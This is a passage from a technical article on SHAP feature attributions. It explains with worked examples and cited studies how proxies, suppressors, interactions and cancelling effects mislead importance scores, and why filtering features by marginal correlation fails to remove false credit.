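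The argument is persuasive about how readers interpret importance. Most people who see "important for predicting diabetes" probably assume some link with diabetes, although the image study presents this as a belief, not a finding. The argument is weaker as a guide to interventions. The proxy in the proxy data is strongly associated with Y but has no effect on it, so the property accepts the kind of feature that misled the marketing team in the subscription example. The property can also exclude a feature that does have an effect, as a drug example below shows.

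### "But the model uses it"

One reply is that f = x1 − x2 depends on X2, so an explanation of f should include that dependence. If the sensor for X2 fails and sends only zeros, the model returns Y + D and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always predicting the average of Y.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test how faithful an explanation is to the model. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add up the effects and check how well the sum reproduces the model on new data. On the suppressor data, marginal SHAP reproduces the model exactly, because its two effects, x1 and −x2, add up to f. An explanation that leaves out X2 and describes X1 by a single curve can recover at most half the variance of the predictions.

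Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means. The output of f is Y, which is independent of X2. If the hum gets louder, X1 and X2 both rise and the prediction stays the same. Changing X2 affects the prediction only if X1 is left alone, and Janzing and colleagues think an explanation should describe this kind of change.

The difference matters when the suppressor is a protected attribute. Suppose D is a patient's sex, and a blood marker has a different baseline for men and women although the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the baseline uses sex as an input, but its predictions are independent of sex. An auditor who sees a large SHAP value for sex might demand that the model stop using it, which would create the dependence the audit was meant to prevent. In the suppressor data, the best model without X2 returns x1/2, and its predictions have a correlation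 of 0.71 with D.

So each side is right about a different quantity. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components* (DEDACT, 2021) distinguishes direct importance, which concerns the model's mechanism, from associative importance, which concerns dependence in the data. X2 in the suppressor data has direct importance but, on its own, no associative importance. In the proxy data with the model 2·x1, X2 has associative importance but no direct importance. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know what the model uses, and that no current method can serve developers, doctors and regulators at once.

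### Information that exists only jointly

The property is also a problem when features have real effects but no marginal association. Suppose 40% of patients are severely ill and take a drug, 40% are mildly ill and don't, and the two remaining combinations make up 10% each. Two features in an example from *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) have this distribution. Suppose also that severe illness raises a risk score by 1 and the drug lowers it by 0.6. Of the patients who take the drug, 80% are severely ill, so their average score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Of those who don't, 20% are severely ill, so their average is also 0.2. The drug therefore has no association with the score and must get zero importance under the property, even though it lowers the score and is the only one of the two features a doctor can prescribe.

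In XOR, neither coin flip is associated with Y on its own, so both must get zero. But SHAP values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is ½ or −½ in every row. No method can meet both requirements. On the suppressor data, a method could meet both by giving X1 the whole corrected value, x1 − x2, and X2 nothing.

Martin and Haufe, who support the property, write that importance based on one feature at a time is not enough, because features can be informative together but not separately. (Their example, the product of two 0/1 coin flips, doesn't show this, because each flip alone helps predict the product. The XOR of the flips would show it.) *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, describes an image benchmark that includes an XOR task with two shapes, each brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether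 the shapes match in this respect. No single pixel is associated with the class, but the benchmark counts all the pixels of both shapes as important.

A weaker requirement is that a feature with non-zero importance be associated with the target given at least one set of other features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that Shapley importances meet this requirement if they use the conditional value function and the model is optimal. These importances divide up the model's accuracy, but the reasoning carries over to SHAP values. If a feature adds no information about the target whichever other features are known, it never changes the target's average given those features, so its conditional SHAP value is zero for an optimal model.

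Marginal SHAP can give non-zero values to features that are unrelated to the target and are not suppressors. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model with interactions on data in which two features were nearly identical and unrelated to the target. The fitted model contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which is close to zero on real rows. For this term, marginal SHAP would assign 0.36 to x1 and −0.36 to x2 whenever both equal 1. Neither feature is a suppressor, because neither improves the predictions.

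The weaker requirement admits XOR features and the drug, but it also admits suppressors, and no statistical rule can always tell them apart. Let Y be a secret bit and D a random key, each a fair coin flip. Let X1 be the encrypted message, which is 1 if Y and D differ and 0 if they match, and let X2 = D. The key is a suppressor because it has no influence on the secret and is useful only for decoding X1. But the data have the same four equally common rows as in the XOR example, where X1 and X2 are coin flips that cause Y. Collecting more rows therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can any importance score computed from them. Martin and Haufe also conclude from their diabetes simulations that telling a suppressor from a cause requires knowing how the data arose, and their cc-Shapley method needs that knowledge as an input.

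## What a marginal-correlation filter removes and what it leaves

A marginal-correlation filter measures how strongly each feature correlates with the target, ignoring the others, and drops the features that score low. The cut-off can be a fixed correlation such as 0.1, a significance test, or a number of features to keep.

Statisticians use such filters on tables with far more columns than rows. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, keep the columns with the largest absolute correlations, for example n/log n of them when there are n rows. They tried this on gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, 38 for training and 34 for testing. The filter cut 7,129 genes to about 20, a second method cut those to 16, and the final classifier misclassified one test patient. When a target has two classes of equal size, the filter ranks columns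 in the same order as a two-sample t-test, which biologists were already using to choose genes. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) describes such screening as common.

In *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking*, Li, Chen and Tong (2021) explain why scientists still study features one at a time when they have tools for studying them jointly. Researchers who look for cancer genes or scan genomes do it partly out of training and convention, and partly because a single feature is easy to plot and interpret. Joint measures such as SHAP also require one model that contains every candidate, which takes a lot of computation with a huge number of features. Li, Chen and Tong accept ranking features one at a time and object only to the usual scores. In their toy example, feature A has a classification error of 10.6% and feature B has 11.3%, so A looks better.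 But if the analyst can tolerate only 1% false positives, A misses 43% of the positive cases and B misses 30%. Correlation and t-tests are not designed to reflect such goals, so Li, Chen and Tong offer other one-feature scores in the R package frc.

Regulation is another motive for dropping features. According to Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, the European Banking Authority recommends that banks avoid inputs without significant predictive information. Schwartz and colleagues select features by SHAP value, which *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes as typical practice.

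Some filters compare features only with one another, not with the target. ARFS, a Python package for feature selection, includes one. In its tutorial, *Is collinearity harmul?*, the filter reduces 33 columns of breast cancer data to 15 but keeps both columns of random numbers that the developers had added. A marginal-correlation filter tends instead to drop random columns and keep duplicates. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) reports two features with a correlation of 0.995 whose SHAP values had opposite signs. Their correlations with any target can differ by at most 0.1, so a marginal-correlation filter would usually keep both or drop both.

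### Retraining, leaving out and hiding

Analysts can apply the filter in three ways, with different effects on the SHAP values that remain.

Analysts can drop the features that correlate weakly with the target and train a new model on the rest. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did something similar with features extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small. They fitted a linear model to 32,768 features, trained a small neural network on 116 of them and computed SHAP values for the network. However, they chose the 116 by their weight in the linear model and how often they were active, not by their correlation with the target.

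Retraining takes time and may reduce accuracy, as *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) notes about removing correlated variables. To avoid retraining, an analyst can keep the original model and exclude the weak features as players in the SHAP calculation, or compute all the SHAP values as usual and delete the weak features' bars from the chart.

The table shows what each choice does to the proxy data when the analyst removes the proxy, X2. It uses conditional SHAP for the row where both features equal 1. The first model, f = 2·x1, ignores X2. The second, the ridge model with a penalty of 0.5, gives X2 a weight of about 0.50.

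| Treatment of X2 | f = 2·x1: SHAP values | f = 2·x1: prediction | Ridge: SHAP values | Ridge: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | X1 1.20, X2 0.80 | 2.00 | X1 0.84, X2 0.73 | 1.57 |
| Drop and retrain | X1 2.00 | 2.00 | X1 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Leave out of the calculation | X1 2.00 | 2.00 | X1 1.47 | 1.57 |
| Hide the bar | X1 1.20 | 2.00 | X1 0.84 | 1.57 |

Hiding X2's bar does not correct X1's value, which is still reduced because X1 shared credit with X2. The reader also can no longer see where the rest of the credit went.

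Leaving X2 out of the calculation works perfectly for f = 2·x1 because the model ignores X2, and an analyst can find that out from the model without computing any correlation with the target. For the ridge model, the remaining SHAP value falls 0.10 short of the prediction, because the model still uses X2 but X2 no longer has a SHAP value. The gap is larger in the suppressor data. For the row where both features equal 2, X1 alone would get a conditional SHAP value of 1, although the prediction equals the average.

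Dropping X2 and retraining gives SHAP values that sum to the new model's prediction minus its baseline. X2 can't get credit because it is no longer an input, so this version of the filter removes the false credit of every feature it catches.

### Why the filter misses proxies

The case for the filter usually runs like this:

1. Irrelevant features get credit because they correlate with important ones.
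2. Irrelevant features correlate only weakly with the target.
3. So dropping the features that correlate weakly with the target removes the false credit.

A feature that correlates strongly with an important feature usually correlates with the target as well, so a marginal-correlation filter tends to keep it. In the proxy data, X2 is related to Y only through X1, so its correlation with Y is its correlation with X1 (ρ = 0.8) times X1's correlation with Y (0.89). The product is about 0.72, far above any usual threshold.

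A threshold of 0.1 would drop X2 only if |ρ| were below about 0.11. The proxy would then hardly matter. For a model that ignores X2, its Shapley effect, or share of the variance of the output, is ρ²/2, which is about 0.6% at that correlation. The filter catches proxies that take almost no credit and keeps the ones that take a lot:

| Correlation of X2 with X1 | Correlation of X2 with Y | Shapley effect of X2 | Threshold of 0.1 |
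|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5% | drops X2 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 4.5% | keeps X2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 12.5% | keeps X2 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 32% | keeps X2 |

A significance test is even more lenient with more data. With 1,000 rows, a test at the 5% level keeps features whose absolute correlation with the target is above about 0.06, so it will usually keep X2 if |ρ| is above 0.07. With 10,000 rows, the threshold for |ρ| falls to about 0.02.

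The filter removes more proxies when the target is very noisy. If X1 correlated with Y at only 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 would remove every proxy with |ρ| below 0.5, including some with a Shapley effect of more than 10%. But it would also remove any real feature whose correlation with the target is less than half that of X1.

Raising the threshold to a value between 0.72 and 0.89 would drop X2 and keep X1, but this works in the proxy data only because X1 is the sole real feature. It can fail when a weaker real feature is added. Suppose Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise, where X3 is another standard normal variable, independent of X1 and X2. The correlations with Y are then 0.82 for X1, 0.65 for the irrelevant X2 and 0.41 for the real feature X3. Every threshold that removes X2 also removes X3. Keeping the top two features fails too, because it selects X1 and X2.

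The first of three weaknesses Fan and Lv list for their own method is that an unimportant feature strongly correlated with an important one can outrank another important feature that is only weakly related to the target. In one of their simulations, the target is Y = 5X1 + 5X2 + 5X3 + noise, and the other columns have no effect on Y. In one setting, every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.9. By their formula, the three important features then correlate with Y at 0.96 and the irrelevant ones at 0.93. With 50 rows and 1,000 columns, the filter keeps about 50 columns, so at least 47 of them are irrelevant even when it finds all three important ones.

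The guarantee that made the method popular covers keeping real features, not removing irrelevant ones. Fan and Lv proved that, as the data grow, the probability that every real feature survives the filter approaches 1, which they call the sure screening property. The proof assumes, among other things, that no real feature has too small an effect, that each real feature is associated with the target on its own, and that the features are not too strongly correlated overall. To remove irrelevant features, Fan and Lv rely on a second method, such as a penalised regression, which considers the surviving features together.

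Replacing correlation with a measure that also detects nonlinear relations wouldn't help with proxies. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a feature's marginal importance as the gain in accuracy from using that feature alone instead of a constant prediction, and notes that this measure can also give a lot of importance to a variable that is merely correlated with the signal. X2 helps predict Y when no other feature is available, so any good one-feature score should rate it highly.

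The filter can also fail to remove redundant features that do affect the target. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X1 determines X2, X2 determines X3 and X3 determines Y, with fresh noise at each step. Once X3 is known, X1 and X2 add no information about Y. If the noise has variance 1 at each step, Shapley's formula gives X1 and X2 together 39% of the explained variance of Y. Their correlations with Y are 0.5 and 0.71, so the filter keeps both.

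### What the filter does remove

The filter works well on columns unrelated to everything else in the table. A flexible model may fit chance patterns in such a column, and marginal SHAP will then correctly give the column a non-zero value because the model uses it. Dropping the column before training prevents this. However, the filter was meant to remove false credit caused by correlation with an important feature, and the false credit here comes from overfitting.

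Even for pure noise columns, the result depends on the number of rows. With 100 rows, about a third of them have a sample correlation with the target above 0.1 in absolute value. With 1,000 rows, about one in 600 does. The problem is worse in wide tables. With 1,000 noise columns and only 60 rows, the largest absolute correlation with the target will typically be above 0.4. A filter computed on the training rows will then keep the columns that happen to fit those rows best, which are also the ones the model is most likely to overfit.

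A rule that keeps a fixed number of features also keeps some irrelevant ones by design. In another of Fan and Lv's simulations, with 200 rows and 1,000 independent columns, only eight columns affect the target, but the n/log n rule keeps 37, so at least 29 of those are irrelevant. The second method, a penalised regression, reduced the typical model to 15 features.

The filter also removes pure suppressors. In the suppressor data, X2 has no correlation with Y, so any threshold drops it. In the retrained model, x1/2, only X1 gets a non-zero SHAP value, but the model is less accurate than the original. The filter would also remove the two nearly identical features in the example from Ewald and colleagues, which are unrelated to the target but received marginal SHAP values of 0.36 and −0.36.

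Some features that work partly by cancelling noise are not pure suppressors. Martin and Haufe use "suppressor" for any feature whose association with the target can change through collider bias, even if the feature is informative on its own. BMI in their diabetes simulation is one example. The filter keeps BMI, so its misleading Shapley values remain.

The argument's first two premises can both be true, but only if several correlations cancel, as they do in Fan and Lv's second simulated example. The target is Y = 5X1 + 5X2 + 5X3 − 10.6·X4 + noise. Every irrelevant column has a correlation of 0.5 with each of X1, X2 and X3 and of 0.71 with X4. The positive and negative contributions cancel exactly, so the irrelevant columns don't correlate with Y. Conditional SHAP still gives them non-zero values for the true model, because knowing one can change the forecast. If only X1 is known, the best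 forecast is 2.5·x1. If an irrelevant column's value z is also known, the forecast becomes 3.33·x1 − 1.67·z. With enough rows, the filter drops all the irrelevant columns and so removes their non-zero SHAP values. It also drops X4, a relevant feature whose correlation with Y cancels in the same way.

Fan and Lv then add a fifth real feature with a coefficient of 1, independent of the others, and write that it correlates less with Y than the irrelevant columns do. This seems to be a slip, because by their formula the new feature has a correlation of about 0.16 with Y, while the irrelevant columns still have zero correlation with it.

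### False credit with independent inputs

A feature can get a non-zero SHAP value for a prediction it did nothing to determine, even when all the inputs are independent. This is central to Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang's long-running case against SHAP. They use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of feature values explains a prediction if fixing those values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and fixing only some of them would not. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set.

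*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a model with three binary inputs that returns x2 when x1 = 1 and x3 when x1 = 0. For the row (1, 0, 1), the model returns 0 because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Those two values are the only minimal set of values in the row that guarantees a 0, so x3 is irrelevant to this prediction.

If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, marginal and conditional SHAP agree, and the SHAP values are −1/4 for x1, −3/8 for x2 and +1/8 for x3. The credit for x3 comes from the half of the orderings in which it is added before x1. In those orderings, the model could still use either x2 or x3, so learning that x3 = 1 raises the expected output by 1/4, which averages to 1/8 over all orderings.

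*Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) gives a more striking example. A decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student at a made-up college will take up. It predicts one for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, except that arts students get 4 if their household is non-urban and 7 if it is urban. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status alone determines the prediction, but its SHAP value is exactly 0. The urban household gets about 0.08 and the field of study gets −0.5. If the tree predicted 2 and 3 activities for the arts students instead of 4 and 7, honours status would get 0.28, the largest value, although the predictions for honours students would be the same.

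The SHAP value is zero because knowing the honours status lowers the expected prediction in some coalitions and raises it in others, and the changes cancel. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises single-row Shapley values for this cancellation.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four binary inputs and found irrelevant features with non-zero SHAP values in more than 99% of them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of binary inputs from four upwards, some function gives an irrelevant feature the largest absolute SHAP value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees, one from a medical application and one about ripe fruit. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one in 19.7% of the possible input rows for the medical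 tree and 16.8% for the other. In five further models built from public data sets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These calculations treat all combinations of inputs as equally likely, which they are not in real data.

One possible objection to the college example is that it treats class labels as quantities. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) answer this in *The Explanation Game* with regression models, whose outputs are quantities. One model has two binary inputs and returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. By choosing its outputs for x1 = 0, they can give x1 a SHAP value of zero and x2 any SHAP value in the row (1, 1).

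A better reply is that SHAP and the logical definition answer different questions, but Huang and Marques-Silva reject it. They can't see what a SHAP value could mean if it can be zero for the feature that determines a prediction and largest for one that plays no part in it. They also note that early advocates of Shapley values promised that a feature with no influence would get a value of zero.

The reply seems right about the mathematics, however. SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and x3 = 1 does raise the forecast for anyone who has not yet seen x1. Raskutti and colleagues point out more generally that each choice of value function comes with its own notion of irrelevance. But Huang and Marques-Silva are persuasive about how people read the charts. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her wants to know what settled the decision,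 and a SHAP value may not show that.

The logical definition is also of little help with proxies and suppressors. In a linear model, changing any input with a non-zero weight changes the prediction, so every input the model uses is relevant, including X2 in the ridge model and X2 in the suppressor data. Marques-Silva and colleagues soften this by letting the user decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same.

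Their 2025 paper traces the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and proposes a different value function. In it, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the row (1, 0, 1), only coalitions that contain both x1 and x2 have a value of 1, so x1 and x2 get ½ each and x3 gets 0. Irrelevant features always get exactly zero. Because v(S) involves no averages, correlation between the inputs can't shift any credit.

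*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. The new tool therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows, which can bring the correlation problem back. For example, take Janzing and colleagues' two coins that always agree, with the model f = x1. If the sample contains only real rows, fixing x2 = 1 leaves only rows with x1 = 1, so x2 alone seems to guarantee the prediction. Then x2, which the model doesn't use, gets half of the credit, as it does under conditional SHAP.

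A marginal-correlation filter can't fix this kind of false credit, because it keeps or drops a whole column, while logical relevance changes from row to row. In the three-input model, x3 is irrelevant in the row (1, 0, 1) but relevant in the row (1, 1, 1), where x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together guarantee the output whatever x1 is. If the output is also the target, x2 and x3 each have a correlation of 0.5 with it, and x1 has a correlation of 0. The filter therefore drops x1, the one input that is relevant in every row, and keeps x3. The best model trained on the remaining two inputs returns their average, and x3's SHAP value for the row (1, 0, 1) is then 1/4, twice its value in the three-input model.

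## What the filter costs

Filtering by marginal correlation can remove useful features, as three small data sets show. For each, the table gives marginal SHAP values for one row before and after the filter, along with R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains.

| Data | Treatment | Row | SHAP values before | SHAP values after | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: Y = X1·X2 | Drop X1 and X2, retrain | X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | X1 0.5, X2 0.5 | none | 1 → 0 |
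| Cancelled effect: Y = X1 − 0.8·X3 | Drop X3, retrain | X1 = 1, X3 = 1 | X1 1, X3 −0.8 | X1 0.36 | 1 → 0.36 |
| Suppressor: X1 = Y + D, X2 = D | Drop X2, retrain | X1 = 2, X2 = 2 | X1 2, X2 −2 | X1 1 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Suppressor, same data | Keep the model, leave X2 out of the SHAP calculation | X1 = 2, X2 = 2 | X1 2, X2 −2 | X1 2 | 1 (same model) |

### Interactions

In the first data set, X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips coded as 1 and −1, and Y is their product. This is the XOR rule with different labels, so neither feature correlates with Y. A model that multiplies the two is always right. The filter drops both, and the best model without them predicts the average, 0, in every row.

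An analyst would notice an empty table, but the damage is harder to spot if another feature survives. Suppose Y = X1·X2 + 0.5·X3, where X3 is a third independent coin flip with the same coding. For the true model, all three features have bars of 0.5. Only X3 correlates with Y (at 0.45), so the filter keeps X3 alone. Its bar is still 0.5, and nothing in the chart shows that the model now explains only 20% of the variance.

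Guyon and Elisseeff pointed out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (2003) that two variables can be useful together even if each is useless by itself. A variable that is useless by itself can also help when combined with a useful one.

The loss is total here only because the coins are fair. If X1 and X2 each equal 1 in 55% of rows, their correlations with the product are just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 still drops both. At 60% the correlations are about 0.20, and the same threshold keeps both. Most real interactions probably produce some marginal correlation like this. The loss also depends on the model. With fair coins, a linear model without product terms cannot use X1 or X2, so it loses nothing. Boosted trees and neural networks can use them, and people often use SHAP to explain those models.

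### Effects that cancel

In the second data set, X1 and X3 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and both affect Y. Raising X3 lowers Y, but rows with a high X3 tend to have a high X1, which raises Y by the same amount. The covariance of X3 with Y is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the filter drops X3.

Dropping X3 also changes the explanation of X1. The retrained model gives X1 a weight equal to its covariance with Y, which is 1 − 0.8·0.8 = 0.36, so the marginal SHAP value of X1 falls by 64% in every row, although its effect on Y has not changed. If X1 is the severity of an illness and X3 is the dose of a drug that lowers the risk of death, the illness looks less dangerous after filtering, because its weight now includes the benefit of the treatment that severely ill patients usually get. Conditional SHAP values change less. In the row where both features equal 1, the value for X1 rises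 from 0.28 to 0.36, and X3, which had a value of −0.08, is no longer in the model.

Something close to this happens with real measurements. In the linear models of body fat percentage in *Variable selection* (Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler, 2018), weight alone gives an adjusted R² of 0.381, and weight and height together give 0.543. But the published coefficients imply that height alone has a correlation of only about −0.03 with body fat, so a filter with any ordinary threshold would drop it. Taller people are leaner at a given weight but also weigh more, and these effects nearly cancel. Dropping height also lowers the marginal SHAP value of weight, from 5.8 to 4.2 percentage points of body fat for someone 10 kg heavier than average.

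The loss also depends on which other columns are in the model. Weight and abdomen circumference together give an R² of 0.722, and adding height raises it only to 0.723. A filter based only on the correlation between height and body fat gives height the same score whether or not the model includes abdomen circumference. Weight's coefficient turns negative once the model includes abdomen circumference, so its SHAP values also change sign.

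### Suppressors

In the suppressor data, retraining without X2 halves R². In the row where both features equal 2, the true value of Y is 0 and the new model predicts 1. The SHAP value of 1 for X1 correctly explains that prediction, but the prediction is worse than the original model's.

In Martin and Haufe's diabetes simulation, the filter would drop carbohydrate intake, so the model could no longer distinguish a high glucose reading caused by a large breakfast from one caused by diabetes.

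An analyst can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original model and leaving X2 out of the SHAP calculation, but then the explanation no longer matches the prediction. With marginal SHAP, X1 gets a value of 2 in a row where the model predicts its average. X1 raised the prediction by 2 and X2 lowered it by 2, but the chart shows only X1's contribution. Over all rows, the reported value is Y + D while the prediction is Y. The error, D, varies as much as the predictions, so reporting the average prediction for every row would be just as accurate.

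### Choosing noise by its correlation

In a wide table, the filter can also keep noise columns that fit the training rows by chance. With 50 rows and 5,000 columns of pure noise, the largest sample correlation with the target is typically about 0.51 in absolute value. If the filter keeps the top ten columns, their correlations will be roughly 0.43 or more, and each will seem to explain about a fifth of the variance. About 170 of the noise columns will have correlations above 0.3, so a real feature with a true correlation of 0.3 would typically rank behind all of them and be dropped.

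A model trained on the ten features that pass the filter will produce a SHAP chart with ten bars, even though none of those features is related to the target. The chart doesn't show this, because SHAP values don't depend on the target. The problem is visible only in the model's accuracy on rows not used in the filtering.

Many researchers have also got that check wrong. In cross-validation, an analyst holds out some of the rows, trains on the rest, tests on the held-out rows, and repeats this until every row has been tested. If the analyst filters the features using all the rows first, the held-out rows affect which features are chosen, and the estimated error is too low. Statisticians call this selection bias.

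*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation with 20 samples and 6,000 genes, all noise. Ten samples were arbitrarily assigned to each of two classes, so a classifier should get about ten of the 20 wrong. Choosing the genes, training the classifier and testing it on the same samples gave no errors in 98.2% of the simulated data sets. Cross-validating only after choosing the genes still gave no errors in 90.2%. Choosing the genes again each time, without the held-out sample, gave a median of 11 errors.

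Simon also cites a breast cancer study in which the error rate for patients who stayed free of disease was 27% with the improper method and 41% with the proper one. The 41% figure appeared only in supplementary material on a website, and the 27% figure got more attention.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured the bias on two real data sets, one with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes, the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. They built a linear classifier by adding genes step by step. With three genes, the cross-validated error was 6.5% for the colon data and 0% for leukaemia when they selected the genes before cross-validation, and about 15% and 5% when they repeated the selection inside each round. Even the higher figures may be slightly low, because the researchers had first used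 all the samples to cut each data set to 400 genes and chose to ignore the small bias from that step.

They then shuffled the class labels of the colon samples 20 times, which removed any real relation between genes and labels. Each time, they started with all the genes and eliminated those least useful to a support vector machine, another kind of classifier. With the selection outside cross-validation, the average error was close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, as expected with random labels.

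Both of these selection methods judge genes in combination, so neither is a marginal-correlation filter. The numbers therefore measure the harm from selecting genes outside cross-validation, not whether a filter is better or worse than other methods. Simon's simulation is closer to the filter, since it selected genes that differed between the two classes.

The correction is simple. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes a nearest-neighbour classifier with a filter that scores each gene separately, by how far apart the class averages are relative to the spread within classes. In each of ten rounds, the researchers set aside a tenth of the samples and ranked the genes again using only the rest.

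This makes the error estimate fair, but it doesn't make the list of features more trustworthy. With thousands of genes, Ambroise and McLachlan expect a repeated selection to share at most a few genes with the original. A SHAP chart of the selected genes may therefore describe one of many possible lists, and the others could look just as convincing.

### Advice from medical statistics

Clinical researchers usually have dozens of candidate variables. Many test each variable against the outcome on its own and keep only the significant ones, which is called univariable or bivariable screening. *Systematic review of variable and functional form selection in Covid-19 prognostic models* (Kammer, Buch and colleagues, 2025) covers 181 regression models and reports univariable selection in more than half of the studies. The median study had 344 patients and 68 events, such as deaths. *A systematic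 review of statistical model selection techniques* (Buch, Kammer and colleagues, 2025), a published abstract on the same review, reports that researchers often combined one-variable tests with other methods without a clear reason and generally ignored the uncertainty that selection adds to the results.

Statisticians have objected to screening for decades. Sun, Shook and Kay called it inappropriate in the title of a 1996 paper. Heinze and Dunkler (2017), in *Five myths about variable selection*, cite that paper when they advise researchers to "completely forget about" screening.

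They give three reasons. A variable's effect can be larger in a joint model than on its own, particularly when several variables raise the outcome but are negatively correlated. Reversing the sign of X3 in the cancelled-effect data creates this situation. Screening can also drop a variable that researchers need to adjust for when they estimate another variable's effect, as it did with the drug dose. Finally, screening adds no stability, because the test results vary from sample to sample.

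That variation can be large. Suppose a feature has a true correlation of 0.1 with the target, and the sample has 344 rows. By a rough calculation, the feature passes a 5% significance test a little less than half of the time, because its sample correlation must be above about 0.106. Two research teams with separate samples of this size would disagree about whether to keep the feature about half the time. When the feature does pass, its sample correlation averages nearly 0.15. In a linear model with uncorrelated features, its weight and SHAP values are then almost 50% too large on average.

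*Risk factors and a predictive model for delayed extubation in children*, a study of children after heart surgery, put only variables with P < 0.10 in one-variable tests into a lasso, then removed more by backward elimination. The screen was meant to keep noise from overwhelming the lasso, and the paper describes the sequence as recommended in methodological guidelines. Heinze and Dunkler instead recommend backward elimination without prior screening. A lasso already sets the weights of weak features to zero, so screening first adds little unless there are very many candidates. It can also remove a variable like X3, which the lasso could have kept.

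The case against screening rests more on arguments and constructed examples than on large comparisons. In *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models*, Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues (2024) list the known harms of selection, including missed variables, biased coefficients and confidence intervals that are too narrow. But they note that few large simulation studies have compared the methods neutrally, and their paper is the plan for such a study. The COVID-19 review group likewise says there is no consensus on which strategy is best.

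### When features far outnumber rows

Heinze and Dunkler want researchers to choose candidate variables by expert knowledge, but nobody can do that for 7,129 genes, most of which have no known connection to the disease. Some methods also fail on such tables. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard way to separate two classes, requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are more genes than samples.

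Simon makes the main statistical argument for filtering. When noise genes outnumber informative ones by orders of magnitude, they can obscure the informative genes' signal, and including too many of them usually reduces accuracy. He accepts some false positives among the selected genes because researchers are only choosing inputs for a predictor and make no claims about particular genes. That reasoning holds for prediction, but not once the researchers publish a SHAP chart of the selected genes and discuss what the top ones do.

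A filter can sometimes find exactly the right features. *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression* (Genovese, Jin and colleagues, 2012) studies when this is possible. With unlimited data, every real feature must have a stronger marginal association with the target than every irrelevant one, so that some threshold separates the two groups.

In the earlier example with Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise and a proxy for X1, the condition holds only if the correlation between the proxy and X1 is below 0.5. In general, suppose there are k real features, all features have variance 1, the real ones have coefficients of the same size b, and no two features have a correlation above μ in absolute value. A real feature's covariance with Y is then at least b − (k − 1)μb in size, and an irrelevant feature's is at most kμb. The filter is sure to separate them if

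μ < 1/(2k − 1)

The limit is 0.2 with three real features and about 0.05 with ten. These are worst-case limits, and a filter can succeed at much higher correlations if they all have the same sign, as in Fan and Lv's simulation with equally correlated columns. But the gap in marginal correlation between real and irrelevant features is then narrow, and sampling error can easily reverse it in a small sample.

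Filtering may also improve accuracy less than one would expect. In Ambroise and McLachlan's tests with the support vector machine, the corrected error stayed about the same as they reduced thousands of genes to around 64, then rose sharply as they removed more. Support vector machines cope well with many inputs, so other classifiers might gain more from filtering.

Simon wrote in 2003 that it was unclear whether searching for good combinations of genes was worth the extra computation compared with testing genes one at a time. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) compares methods on the same 72 leukaemia samples. It ranks genes by relative importance, a family of measures that divide the explained variance among correlated predictors. One such ranking followed by ridge regression outperformed Fan and Lv's filter followed by ridge regression, and it used significantly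 fewer genes. It also matched the best method in the comparison, a variant of the lasso that kept about 25 genes. With only 72 patients, a few cases can change which method performs best.

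## Remedies matched to the cause

A marginal-correlation filter applies one rule to three problems with different causes. To choose a better remedy, an analyst first has to find out why the irrelevant feature got its SHAP value. Three tests can largely determine this.

- **Change the feature and leave the other inputs alone.** Replace its value in real rows with values from elsewhere in its column and see whether the output moves. In a linear model the weight gives the answer, and in a tree model a feature that no tree splits on cannot move the output.
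- **Check its association with the target.** Correlation misses curves such as Y = X², so it is safer to train a flexible model on that feature alone and see whether it beats a constant prediction on held-out rows.
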